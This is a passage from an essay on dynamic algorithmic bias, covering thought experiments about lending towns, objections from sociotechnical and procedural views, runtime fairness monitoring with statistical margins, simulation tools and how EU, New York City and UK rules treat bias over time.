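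The sum of the yearly gaps depends on how many years it covers. For example, if a lender has a 20-point gap, a quick reform might cut it to 5 points next year and hold it there, while a slow reform might cut it by 2 points a year until it was gone. Over ten years, the yearly gaps add up to 50 points under the quick reform and 90 under the slow one. After 18 years both totals are 90, and from then on the slow reform has the lower total. But someone who needs a loan in year three would face a 14-point gap under the slow reform and a 5-point gap under the quick one. Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general rule for weighing harm to people now against harm to people later.

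The other reply is that a decision can be worth making for what people learn from it. In a clinical trial, some patients miss out on a treatment that turns out to work, and doctors then know how to treat everyone else. Similarly, a bank can only find out whether the people it refuses would repay by lending to some of them. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, ask when the burden of this kind of exploration falls disproportionately on one group. But this reply is weaker than the one about timescales. Knowledge from a trial matters largely because it leads to better decisions, and a sum over a long enough period would include the effects of those decisions, although nobody can calculate that sum in advance.

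Fazelpour and colleagues would judge a trajectory by its robustness as well as its course over time. A trajectory is robust if it would still turn out well under somewhat different conditions. Suppose one hiring policy leaves a 3-point gap whatever other employers do, while another leaves no gap if all employers comply and a 15-point gap if some do not. The second policy has the smaller expected gap only if the chance of full compliance is above 80%. Fazelpour and colleagues doubt that anyone can know such probabilities outside toy examples, so they treat robustness as a reason in its own right to prefer a policy.

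Choosing which conditions an algorithm should take into account is partly an ethical decision. In one hypothetical case, an algorithm ranks two candidates for a job serving customers in a very racist society, and the better-qualified candidate belongs to a minority. If the algorithm takes the customers' racism into account, it may rank the other candidate higher, and an employer who follows that ranking goes along with the racism. If it ignores the racism, it will misjudge how the job is likely to go for the better-qualified candidate.

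Fazelpour and colleagues also want people to examine how they represent a trajectory. An employer that only wants to avoid doing further harm needs to know much less about candidates than one that wants to make up for luck in family background and schooling, so the two would model the same job market differently. The recommendation to consider several perspectives is sensible, but it concerns how a trajectory is described, and describing the same events differently doesn't make them any more or less fair.

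### Two towns with the same gap

A sceptic could accept most of this and still hold that dynamic bias is only static bias measured repeatedly. On this view, a gap in December is the same kind of thing as a gap in January, and a series of such gaps is not a new kind of bias.

To test whether dynamic bias is a distinct kind of bias, imagine two towns, Alder and Birch, each with one bank. Every year, 100 qualified people from group A and 100 from group B apply to each bank for loans. Each bank approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Group B always gets the lower rate in Alder, while in Birch the groups alternate each year.

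| Over four years | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap each year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Group A's rate minus group B's | +20, +20, +20, +20 | +20, −20, +20, −20 |
| Average of those differences | +20 | 0 |
| Approved from group A | 320 of 400 | 280 of 400 |
| Approved from group B | 240 of 400 | 280 of 400 |

An auditor who records only the size of the gap will get identical results for the two towns. Many fairness metrics also record only the size. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, point out that such metrics are often "anonymous", meaning the result does not depend on who gains and who loses. Economists want this property in a measure of income inequality, but it makes a metric less useful for judging discrimination.

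*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) uses indices from economics to follow unfairness over time in how online platforms treat people as sources of knowledge, for example by giving some users less credibility than they deserve. The paper measures each shortfall from the ideal and then how unevenly the shortfalls are spread. If such an index is anonymous, recalculating it every year would not separate Alder from Birch, but comparing the shortfalls group by group would.

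So the sceptic is right that a time-indexed metric can capture the difference between the towns, as long as it keeps track of the groups. The signed gap does this and is as simple as any static metric.

Tracking groups is not always enough. If the same 200 people apply every year, everyone in Birch has an average approval rate of 70%. If each person applies only once in their life, someone from group B whom the bank refuses in a bad year does not benefit from the good year that follows. The group figures are the same in both cases, so the auditor would have to follow individuals to tell them apart. It also matters how long the groups go before swapping places. If they swapped every 20 years, the average gap over 40 years would still be zero, but a person who did all their borrowing in the first 20 would fare exactly as they would in Alder.

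A sceptic can accept all of these refinements, because they still measure who got what and when. A third town, Cedar, is a harder case for the sceptic. Its yearly figures are the same as Alder's, but the causes differ. In Alder, qualified people in group B look risky because earlier refusals pushed them into expensive debt. In Cedar, they look risky because the bank's model counts defaults among an applicant's neighbours, and the bank once lent to many people in group B who could not repay. Lending more freely to group B would probably narrow the gap in Alder, but it could widen the gap in Cedar. As long as neither bank changes its policy, nobody could tell the two towns apart from their yearly gaps, however long the record.

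Robustness creates a similar problem, because it concerns what would have happened under other conditions, which a record does not show. The sceptic can correctly answer that testing the model on a hypothetical population, such as next year's applicants after a recession, would produce one more static gap. But to choose the right population, the tester has to know how people would respond to the bank's decisions, and measuring the present gap more often does not reveal that.

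### Drawing a larger boundary

Another objection is that dynamic bias is really the static bias of a larger system. If judges' reactions to a risk score affect who goes to jail, perhaps the tester defined the system too narrowly. If the system includes the judges, the score's changing bias becomes a static bias of the court.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) provide much of the support for this view in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They hold that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and not of the tools within them. They describe several traps for researchers who leave out the social setting. One is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two groups. A judge overrules 10% of those recommendations for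 group A and 30% for group B, and never releases anyone against the tool's advice. The release rates are then 54% and 42%, a gap of 12 percentage points that is absent from the tool's recommendations.

The **ripple effect trap**, which concerns change more directly, is the failure to understand how a new technology alters the behaviour and values of the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, resent a private company's influence, or use scores differently after seeing a great many. At sentencing, a score for dangerousness may lead courts to give more weight to locking up dangerous people and less to other aims of punishment, such as rehabilitation, which have no score. Selbst and colleagues also cite the sociologist Steve Barley's study of the arrival of CT scanners in two hospitals, where the machines became a resource in an existing power struggle between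 radiologists and technicians.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) takes a similar position. Narayanan helped write the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, and calls that work a long exercise in disillusionment. In his view, asking whether an algorithm's statistical properties are fair is "effectively a category error", because those properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. He wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the organisation, its staff, the people it makes decisions about and the wider society.

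His example from Kentucky is persuasive. When the state introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research by Megan Stevenson that he quotes, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose release rates rise by 20 points in rural counties and 5 points in urban ones, and that 80% of white defendants but only 20% of Black defendants are in rural counties. The average rise is then 17 points for white defendants and 8 for Black defendants. A test of the scores alone could not have predicted the gap in Kentucky.

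The objection is therefore right about where much of the bias lies, but moving the boundary does not make the bias static. A test of the whole court in January measures how judges use the scores in January. If they rely on the scores more by December, the larger system has changed and the January result is out of date. To avoid this, the tester would have to include everything that responds to the court's decisions, and work out how each year's situation leads to the next:

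S_{t+1} = T(S_t)

Here S_t is the state of the whole system in year t, including the judges, the defendants and the records, and T is the rule that turns it into next year's state. T can stay the same while the gap changes every year, much as a language model with fixed weights can behave differently as its context changes. Someone could call this fixed rule the static bias of the larger system. But finding T requires knowing how the system changes, which the objection was meant to make unnecessary.

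Widening the boundary also has a practical limit. Selbst and colleagues accept that including everyone and everything connected with a tool would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They suggest including at least one social element as well as the technical one, and being clear about which parts a fairness guarantee covers. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) adds that abstraction is also a general principle of sociotechnical systems, so engineers are not the only ones who leave things out.

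"Category error" also seems too strong. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening résumés after finding a gender bias in it, and Narayanan himself counts this among the few cases in which a discriminatory algorithm adequately explains the problem. If so, it can make sense to call a component biased, even though the fairness of the final result depends on much else. And if calling an algorithm fair were always a category error, the objection would apply to a single test as much as to a series of them.

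Some complaints would remain even if there were no gap between groups, either at one moment or over time. Narayanan asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People who object to jailing anyone for crimes they might commit would still object. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of a judge who denies parole to every defendant regardless of the facts, so that the gap between groups is always zero.

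### Judging procedures instead

The remaining objection is that, even if trajectories are the right thing to judge, people may not be able to predict them well enough to act on the judgement. The social theorist Jon Elster takes this worry further than most in *Securities Against Misrule* (2013), where he describes a "double indeterminacy" in which people disagree about which outcomes are good and about which policies would bring them about. There are plausible theories on every side and no way to prove any of them. He estimates that the *Financial Times* published dozens of explanations of the financial crisis within a few years, each with complete confidence.

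This leaves room for abuse, because anyone who already favours a policy can choose a causal model that justifies it. Elster's examples include economists who found that each execution prevents up to 18 murders, a result he attributes to fragile statistics. Models of lending can be abused in the same way. A bank that wanted to lend less to group B could assume, as Zhang and colleagues do in one scenario, that acceptance makes people less motivated to become qualified, while a bank that wanted to lend more could assume that acceptance helps people become qualified.

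Elster's solution is to judge procedures. He would protect decisions from self-interest, passion, prejudice and bias, and then "let the chips fall where they may". Certain facts can be kept from the people deciding, as when musicians audition for a committee that does not know their gender. He also mentions guarding against false patterns by locking away half the data until after choosing which models to fit. Engineers do much the same when they hold out a test set. Elster wrote about juries, assemblies and elections and mostly left expert decisions aside, so it was Fazelpour and colleagues who applied his view to algorithms.

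Chouldechova and Roth raise the same difficulty from within computer science, in a 2018 report that came out of a workshop with about fifty experts. They accept that long-run effects matter. If a college lowers its admission standard for one group, for instance, the group may become better qualified over time, because more of its children will have parents who went to college and because a place will seem worth working for. But they judge that most models of these effects make "brittle" predictions, which depend heavily on the models' assumptions, and give no robust guidance on what to do. Later models, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, can still be very sensitive to their assumptions.

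Fazelpour and colleagues agree with much of Elster's diagnosis but reject his solution. A good procedure can still lead to terrible results, so someone needs the power to overrule it, and they can use that power only by judging outcomes. Calling something a bias also presupposes a view about what a good decision would be. Barber develops this point in *Institutional Cures For Cognitive Ailments*, a review of Elster's book. When people vote one after another in public, the early votes put pressure on later voters. This is a flaw in a jury but could be an advantage in a legislature, if part of the legislature's purpose is to build consensus. Marginal Revolution's *Securities Against Misrule, the new Jon Elster book* (2013) raises the question of how anyone could evaluate a change in procedure without comparing outcomes. Elster himself concedes that designing institutions always requires some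 attention to consequences.

The same difficulty arises in lending and hiring. Whether hiding applicants' groups from a decision-maker makes a procedure better depends on its consequences. It may remove prejudice, but it would also rule out the temporary hiring rule that leads to lasting equality in Hu and Chen's model.

Elster's argument also doesn't support relying on a single test. A bank that tests its model in January and relies on the result in December is also forecasting, because it assumes that nothing relevant will change, and that forecast can be as brittle as any other. A fairness metric measures the results of decisions, but Selbst and colleagues note that the law mostly works differently. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, although she loses her job either way.

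Fazelpour and colleagues propose looking for policies that do reasonably well under many assumptions, which requires less knowledge than finding the best policy. The earlier example of 100 people in group B, whose credit scores rise or fall with the bank's decisions, shows how this could work. The figures are changes in the group's mean score.

| Share of group B approved | If refusals do no harm | If each refusal costs 50 points |
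|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 | −39.75 |
| 30% | +6.75 | −28.25 |
| 60% | −4.50 | −24.50 |

Approving 30% is the best of these policies if refusals are harmless, and less than 4 points worse than the best if they are harmful. A bank that could not find out how much a refusal lowers scores would still have a good reason to choose it. But the choice is robust only across the possibilities the bank has considered. If a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, approving 30% would leave the group's mean score about 34 points lower than approving 60% would.

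Sometimes no policy does tolerably well across the plausible models. Selbst and colleagues think that when a social system is too complex to model properly, people should strongly resist introducing the technology. The objection that nobody can predict the technology's effects is then a reason not to deploy it, rather than to ignore those effects.

### What survives of the distinction

The examples don't support the strongest claim about dynamic bias, that it is a separate kind of unfairness. When the bank in Birch turns away qualified people in group B because the model underrates them, they have the same complaint as people in Alder. Change also doesn't make a gap worse in itself. The signed gap changes every year in Birch and never in Alder, so by definition only Birch has dynamic bias, but most people would probably be more worried about Alder.

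It is also hard to show that a trajectory has moral value beyond what happens to each person and when. Choosing between quick and slow reform is difficult because each burdens different people, and robustness matters because people could get hurt if conditions change. Fazelpour and colleagues are right that nobody can simply add up yearly gaps, but a fuller account of who gains and who loses might still be enough to evaluate a trajectory.

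There is still a smaller difference between static and dynamic bias, which is the evidence needed to judge them. To judge static bias, a tester needs a model, a population, a metric and a view about which gaps are unfair. To judge whether a bank treated people fairly over ten years, the tester also needs to know who was disadvantaged each time. To say what the bank should do next, the tester needs to know how its decisions affect the people it decides about. Even continuous and perfectly accurate measurement would not remove this last requirement, because Alder and Cedar have identical gaps every year but need opposite policies.

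### Responsibility for bias that nobody designed

A gap that develops during use may not have been introduced by anyone. Fazelpour and Lipton observe that fairness metrics address whether there is discrimination, but not who discriminated or what the current decision-maker ought to do. If unequal schooling leads to unequal hiring, an employer's hiring figures do not show how much of the gap the employer caused.

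Blame for what has happened differs from responsibility for what happens next. Blame normally depends on what someone could have foreseen and prevented, so it does not require intent. Ensign and colleagues described runaway feedback in policing in 2017, so a police department that now trains software on its own officers' discoveries can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. A bank whose gap widened because a factory closed is less to blame, since it did nothing wrong when the gap appeared. But the bank still sets the approval threshold, so once it knows about the gap, it is responsible for leaving the threshold unchanged.

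*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) applies the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work to cases in which many people contribute to an injustice, mostly while following accepted rules. The paper's example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and raise the rent. She applies for a loan, and the company's algorithm, which satisfies the equal opportunity criterion, grants her the maximum. The company advertises this as social justice. Mandy still can't afford to live in the city, and she is likely to end up deep in debt.

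On Young's account, everyone who takes part in the processes behind such an injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility to change them, whether or not they are to blame. How much each person should do depends on their power to change the process, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others. In lending, the bank and the company that supplies its model have the most power. Rejected applicants have the strongest interest in change but little power, so they may contribute mainly by organising to put pressure on the bank. Existing groups such as unions, churches and shareholders' associations could help.

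Young's account explains why people can be responsible for an outcome that nobody intended. It is less useful for deciding who must do what, since the four considerations can point to different people and Young gives no formula for combining them. It could also understate how much some of those involved are to blame. The technology company in Mandy's city made a large and identifiable contribution to her situation, so it may deserve ordinary blame as well as a share of the responsibility for putting things right.

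Narayanan thinks some of these questions should be settled through democratic politics. Scholars can work out how unequal Amazon's delivery areas are, but he does not think they should decide how much of the country's past injustice the company has to remedy. He also stresses the rights to an explanation and an appeal, among others, which people can use while a system is running even if nobody predicted its bias. Institutions have often failed to provide these rights when using automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign in 2021.

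## How bias is monitored and audited after deployment

A bank can correct a gap that develops during use only if someone notices it. A monitor can help. It is a small program that tracks the bank's decisions as they happen and keeps a current estimate of the gap. An outside auditor could run one without access to the bank's model, because it uses only the decisions and some facts about the applicants. Henzinger and colleagues tested monitors on lending and college admissions examples, and each update took less than a millisecond, so computing power is not an obstacle. The main difficulty is knowing how far to trust the estimate.

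### From decisions to an estimate

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective*, reduce the problem to coin tosses. An approval is heads, a refusal is tails, and the coin's chance of landing heads is the group's underlying approval rate. For each group, the monitor repeats three steps:

1. It records the latest decision as x = 1 for an approval or x = 0 for a refusal.
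2. It updates the group's average, R. After t decisions, R_t = ((t − 1) × R_{t−1} + x_t) ÷ t.
3. It attaches a margin of error, ε, and reports the range from R_t − ε to R_t + ε.

The estimated gap is the difference between the two groups' averages.

Someone who only wants to know what share of past applicants got loans can skip the third step, because the average is that share. The margin matters when estimating the underlying approval rate, because the observed share can differ from it by chance. For example, a bank that gives both groups the same chance of a loan may still approve 14 of the first 20 applicants from one group and 10 of the first 20 from the other.

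Monitoring also requires an assumption about how the rate can change. Cano and colleagues show this with a coin that always lands tails for the first k tosses and always lands heads afterwards. Since k could be any number, a million tails in a row do not show whether the coin will ever switch. Monitoring can therefore update what is known about a gap, but it can't establish the long-run gap unless something limits how the system changes.

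### How many decisions it takes

The simplest assumption is that the rate never changes and that each decision is independent of the others. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true rate, then gives the margin:

ε = √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × n))

Here n is the number of decisions and δ is the chance of error that the auditor accepts. To estimate one group's approval rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor sets ε to 0.05 and δ to 0.05:

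n = ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 738

Estimating the gap between two groups with the same precision takes 1,476 decisions from each group, because both averages contain error. Measuring equal opportunity takes more decisions, since it is calculated only from people who would repay. If 30% of group B would repay, the auditor needs about 4,920 applicants from that group to get 1,476 who would.

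These numbers are conservative. Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true rate is, and the approximation in most statistics textbooks would give 385 instead of 738. But 738 may be too few if the auditor looks at the result more than once or doesn't fix the time in advance.

A monitor that reports after every decision has many chances to be wrong. If it made 20 checks on separate batches of data, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 64%. Successive checks on a growing record share most of their data, so the chance of an error grows more slowly. But Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor that only limits the chance of error at each check will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs forever. That matters if the bank changes its policy, or a regulator opens an investigation, the first time the range excludes a fair result.

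They call a margin that is reliable at any one chosen moment "pointwise sound", and one that is reliable at all moments together "uniformly sound". Their uniform margin is:

ε_t = √(1.1 × (2 × ln(π × ln(t) ÷ √6) + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ t)

With 95% confidence, the two margins compare as follows, in percentage points:

| Decisions so far | Margin for a single check | Margin that covers every check |
|---|---|---|
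| 100 | 13.6 | 28.2 |
| 738 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| 3,700 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

Continuous checking therefore takes about five times as many decisions to reach a five-point margin. Checking on a fixed schedule takes far fewer. An auditor who plans exactly four checks can allow each a 1.25% chance of error, which keeps the total within 5% and requires about 1,015 decisions by the first check.

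Bias is harder to monitor when decisions depend on one another. Cano and colleagues describe a process that rarely switches between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But a monitor designed for a single coin could record thousands of tosses with about 90% heads and report a bias with high confidence. A bank's lending might follow this pattern if it alternated between generous and strict periods depending on its funds.

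There is a method for such cases, but it requires an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the process takes to lose the influence of its starting point. For the same five-point margin at a single check, the formula gives 738 times nine times the mixing time, or about 66,400 decisions when the mixing time is only 10 decisions.

### When the rate moves

Suppose a bank has approved 80% of its first 1,000 applicants from group B, and a manager then raises the required score, which lowers the rate to 60%. After another 200 applicants, the average approval rate over the whole record is 76.7%. Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 points, so the monitor reports a range from about 73% to 81%, well above the current rate of 60%. The bank would have to make 3,000 decisions at the new rate before the average came within five points of 60%.

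The range is still correct for the average of the underlying rates over all 1,200 decisions, which might be what matters to a court judging the bank's conduct over the whole period, but someone who applies tomorrow cares about the current rate. Cano and colleagues treat these as separate quantities, and they are equal only when the rate is constant.

The monitor could discard old decisions. If it kept only the latest 200, its average would be close to 60%, but the margin would be 9.6 points. Keeping the latest 738 would reduce the margin to 5 points, but if the rate were falling steadily by one point every 100 decisions, the average would lag about 3.7 points behind it. A longer window reduces the effect of luck but increases the lag, and the best length depends on how fast the rate is changing, which the auditor doesn't yet know.

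*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes monitors that keep old observations and correct them for known changes. One monitor tracks the gap between two groups' average credit scores, so it measures how lending affects people as well as who gets a loan. It relies on a "change function", a rule that gives each event's effect on the group's average.

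For example, suppose a group has 100 people, and repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score while defaulting removes 150. Each repayment then raises the group's average by 0.75 points, and each default lowers it by 1.5. The first applicant has a score of 610 and defaults. The second has a score of 590, but the group's average has just fallen by 1.5, so the monitor adds 1.5 back and counts the score as 591.5. Its estimate of the original average is (610 + 591.5) ÷ 2 = 600.75. The second applicant repays, which brings the net change to −0.75 and the estimate of the current average to 600. Each later applicant improves the estimate, even though the average keeps changing.

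Henzinger and colleagues stress that their monitors need no knowledge of the bank's policy or of how likely people are to repay. This is an advantage for an outside auditor, but relying on the change function is still a strong assumption. Suppose the function treats refusals as harmless, when each one actually lowers the applicant's score by 50 points. After 40 refusals in a row, the group's average would be 20 points lower. The monitor would detect only about half of that fall, from the lower scores of later applicants, so its estimate would be about 10 points too high. The researchers tested the monitors on simulated lending, where they could supply the correct change function.

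Cano and colleagues also discuss enforcers, which change decisions instead of only reporting on them. Suppose an enforcer must ensure that a bank approves at least 45 of its next 100 applicants from group B, and the bank has approved 36 of the first 90. The enforcer must then ensure that at least nine of the last ten get loans, whoever they are. This would meet the target by treating late applicants very differently from early ones. Methods for minimizing these interventions have mostly been developed for a known, constant rate, when a monitor is least needed.

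### Late outcomes, unrecorded groups and small numbers

The calculations so far assume complete records. A bank knows at once whether it has approved someone, but it may take years to learn whether that person repays. Henzinger and colleagues assume for simplicity that the decision and its outcome happen in the same step. With three-year loans, a true positive rate calculated today describes decisions from three years ago. Data on missed payments in the first few months are available sooner, but they may predict eventual default less well for people with irregular incomes, and so for groups in which such incomes are more common.

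A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The invented bank knows that 48 people in group A and 24 in group B repaid. It refused 46 people in group A and 70 in group B. If none of those it refused would have repaid, the true positive rate was 100% for both groups. If all of them would have, the rates were 51% for group A and 26% for group B. The bank's records are therefore compatible with anything from a 74-point gap against group B to a 49-point gap against group A, even though the actual gap was zero.

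The bank could narrow this range by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. A 10% sample would include seven of the 70 in group B. Six of the 70 would have repaid, so the sample would include 0.6 of them on average. The bank would need far more applicants, and would have to accept many defaults, to learn much about those it wrongly refuses.

Many organisations don't know which group an applicant belongs to. They can guess from a stand-in such as a postcode, but wrong guesses distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose a bank approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, the groups are equally large, and the stand-in puts 20% of each group in the other. The approval rates would appear to be 76% and 64%, so a 20-point gap would look like 12 points. This assumes the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. If the misclassified members of group B are mostly prosperous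 people living in group A's neighbourhoods, the people still counted in group B would be worse off than the group as a whole, which could make the gap look too large.

Directly recording ethnicity or health raises privacy concerns, and European law restricts it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, extended an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception previously covered only providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. They may process such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy, but a company that wants to check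 whether a corrected gap has returned may have to collect the data again.

Small groups are hard to monitor even with perfect records. If a bank gets 1,000 applications a month and 3% come from one minority, it will take about two years to collect 738 decisions about that minority, and about ten years to collect the 3,700 needed for continuous checking, during which the rate could change several times. In the veterans' surgery study, small numbers also left the pneumonia gap between men and women very uncertain.

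Combining small groups can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a bank approves 80% of men in group A and women in group B, but 60% of women in group A and men in group B, and the four categories are the same size. The approval rate is then 70% for both sexes and both groups, so an auditor would find the 20-point differences only by examining all four categories. But each category has half as many people as the group it belongs to, so the auditor needs twice as long to reach the same precision.

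### Simulation before release

Simulation can reveal unfairness earlier than monitoring, if someone can describe how people will respond to the system. *FairSense*, by She, Biswas and colleagues, automates this simulation for developers who are still choosing a design. Developers supply the possible designs, a dataset that represents the population, and a range of assumptions about how decisions change that population. The software simulates each combination many times, because people's responses are partly random, and then calculates how much each design choice or assumption contributes to the growth in unfairness.

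The researchers applied it to three cases. In lending, they varied the lender's policy (maximise profit or enforce equal opportunity), how heavily a default counts against a loan's value to the bank, how many points a borrower gains by repaying or loses by defaulting, and how strongly scores respond overall. Together, these settings made 768 combinations. The opioid case concerned software that scores patients' risk of addiction and influences what doctors prescribe. The policing case resembled the urn model of Ensign and colleagues.

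| Case | Measure of unfairness | Average at the start | Average at the end | Largest influence on its growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Gap in approval rates | – | 3.2 points above the start | The lender's policy (77% of the variation) |
| Opioid scores | Gap in average risk score between men and women | 0.3% | 2.9% | The type of model (97%) |
| Policing | Uneven allocation of patrols between districts | 0.7% | 21.5% | How much crime police discover outside the predicted hotspots (69%) |

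In the policing simulations, unfairness grew less when police discovered more of the crime outside the hotspots and grew more when they discovered a larger share inside them, which fits the urn model. However, police discovered fewer incidents in total under the designs that spread patrols more evenly.

The lending analysis measured the maximum increase in unfairness, so a lender with a constant 30-point gap in approval rates would score better than one whose gap rose from 2 points to 8. The researchers conclude that maximising profit is fairer in the long term because the gap grew less under that policy than under equal opportunity, but this conclusion needs care given how they measured unfairness. The measure is suitable for finding designs that get worse, but a developer who used it alone could choose a design with a large, constant gap.

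The shares in the last column also depend on the ranges the researchers chose. They assumed a default lowers a borrower's score by 16 to 40 points, and within that range the size of the penalty hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues, who used the same credit data, assumed a drop of 150 points. If the simulations had included penalties that large, assumptions about borrowers might have explained more of the variation and the lender's policy less.

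She, Biswas and colleagues did not test their predictions against real deployments. They say this would be extremely difficult, and ethically questionable because it would mean running unfair systems on real people. Instead, they note that their results agree with earlier work on lending and policing. This is fairly weak support, since their simulations borrow much of their design from that work, and models with similar assumptions should give similar results.

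Simulation is more useful for deciding what to monitor. If the results barely change when the penalty for default varies across its plausible range, the bank need not spend much effort measuring it. If they change a lot, the bank should measure the penalty early and rerun the simulation with the real figure. The researchers suggest using runtime monitors in this way to check and update a simulation's assumptions.

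### How the rules treat time

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, has an explicit rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such loop with appropriate measures.

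This plainly covers policing software that learns daily from what patrols find. It is less clear whether it covers a credit model that engineers retrain once a year. It does not seem to cover a model with fixed weights, because the model does not learn, even if its refusals create a feedback loop by damaging applicants' finances and so lowering their scores when they next apply.

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. This requirement might cover more than the duty about feedback loops, since *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one source of distribution shift, alongside ordinary changes such as a hospital's new X-ray machine. But it is also much vaguer than that duty.

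Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. In principle this can detect a change from any source, but the provider is often a software company, while the records of decisions and outcomes belong to the bank or employer that uses the software. The Act's preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from police and other law enforcement bodies. That could exclude some of the patrol records an auditor would need to detect runaway feedback.

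Neither article has had much practical effect yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to National Law Review, this date applies to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, while AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Article 72 is not formally postponed, but it will have little effect until the requirements it refers to apply. The European Union also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

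The delay is partly due to unfinished technical standards, which would set out in detail how companies can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated in 2026) lists only one finished standard on high-risk systems, covering quality management, as of October 2026.

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. According to the amendment, companies can generally keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change its design. A change in the population does not end the exemption, so a credit model could remain exempt even if its applicants, and the gap between groups, changed completely.

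Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates each category's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. The invented bank's approval rates of 54% and 30% would give group B a ratio of 0.56. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

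A yearly audit can reveal that a gap has changed, whatever the reason, if the data are recent and come from the employer's own applicants. The city's rules allow audits to use other employers' data in some cases, and test data when there are too few real records. Auditors may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest groups can go unmeasured. Because the ratio uses only selection rates, it would miss a concept shift that leaves those rates unchanged.

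Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may be unusually favourable.

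Enforcement has not made up for this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, discusses the causes of change in more detail. In its March 2023 guidance, it warns about emergent bias, feedback loops and the main kinds of distribution shift (ICO, 2023). It tells organisations to monitor a system's performance across groups after deployment, and more often where mistakes would do more harm. It also recommends recording when staff overrule the system and how many people challenge its decisions as unfair. Complaints may reveal a problem before there are enough decisions for a statistical test, although some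 groups are probably less likely to complain than others. The ICO leaves the metric, sample size and timetable to each organisation, and its guidance covers fairness only under data protection law, not discrimination law.

The four approaches check different premises behind a single test:

| Rule | No outside change in the population | Deployment does not alter the population | The model behaves as it did in the test | Fair moments add up to a fair period |
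|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Indirectly, through resilience | Only for systems that keep learning | Partly, through resilience and feedback | Not tested |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Yes, if the provider gets suitable data | Effects may show up, but not their cause | Yes | Not tested |
| Local Law 144 | Once a year, for selection rates | Effects may show up, but not their cause | Once a year, for selection rates | Not tested |
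| ICO guidance | Yes | Yes, as a risk to monitor | Yes | Not tested |

None of these rules requires a fairness criterion that covers a whole period, such as return parity. Because of Simpson's paradox, an employer in New York could publish a perfect impact ratio every year and still have a gap between groups when two years are combined.
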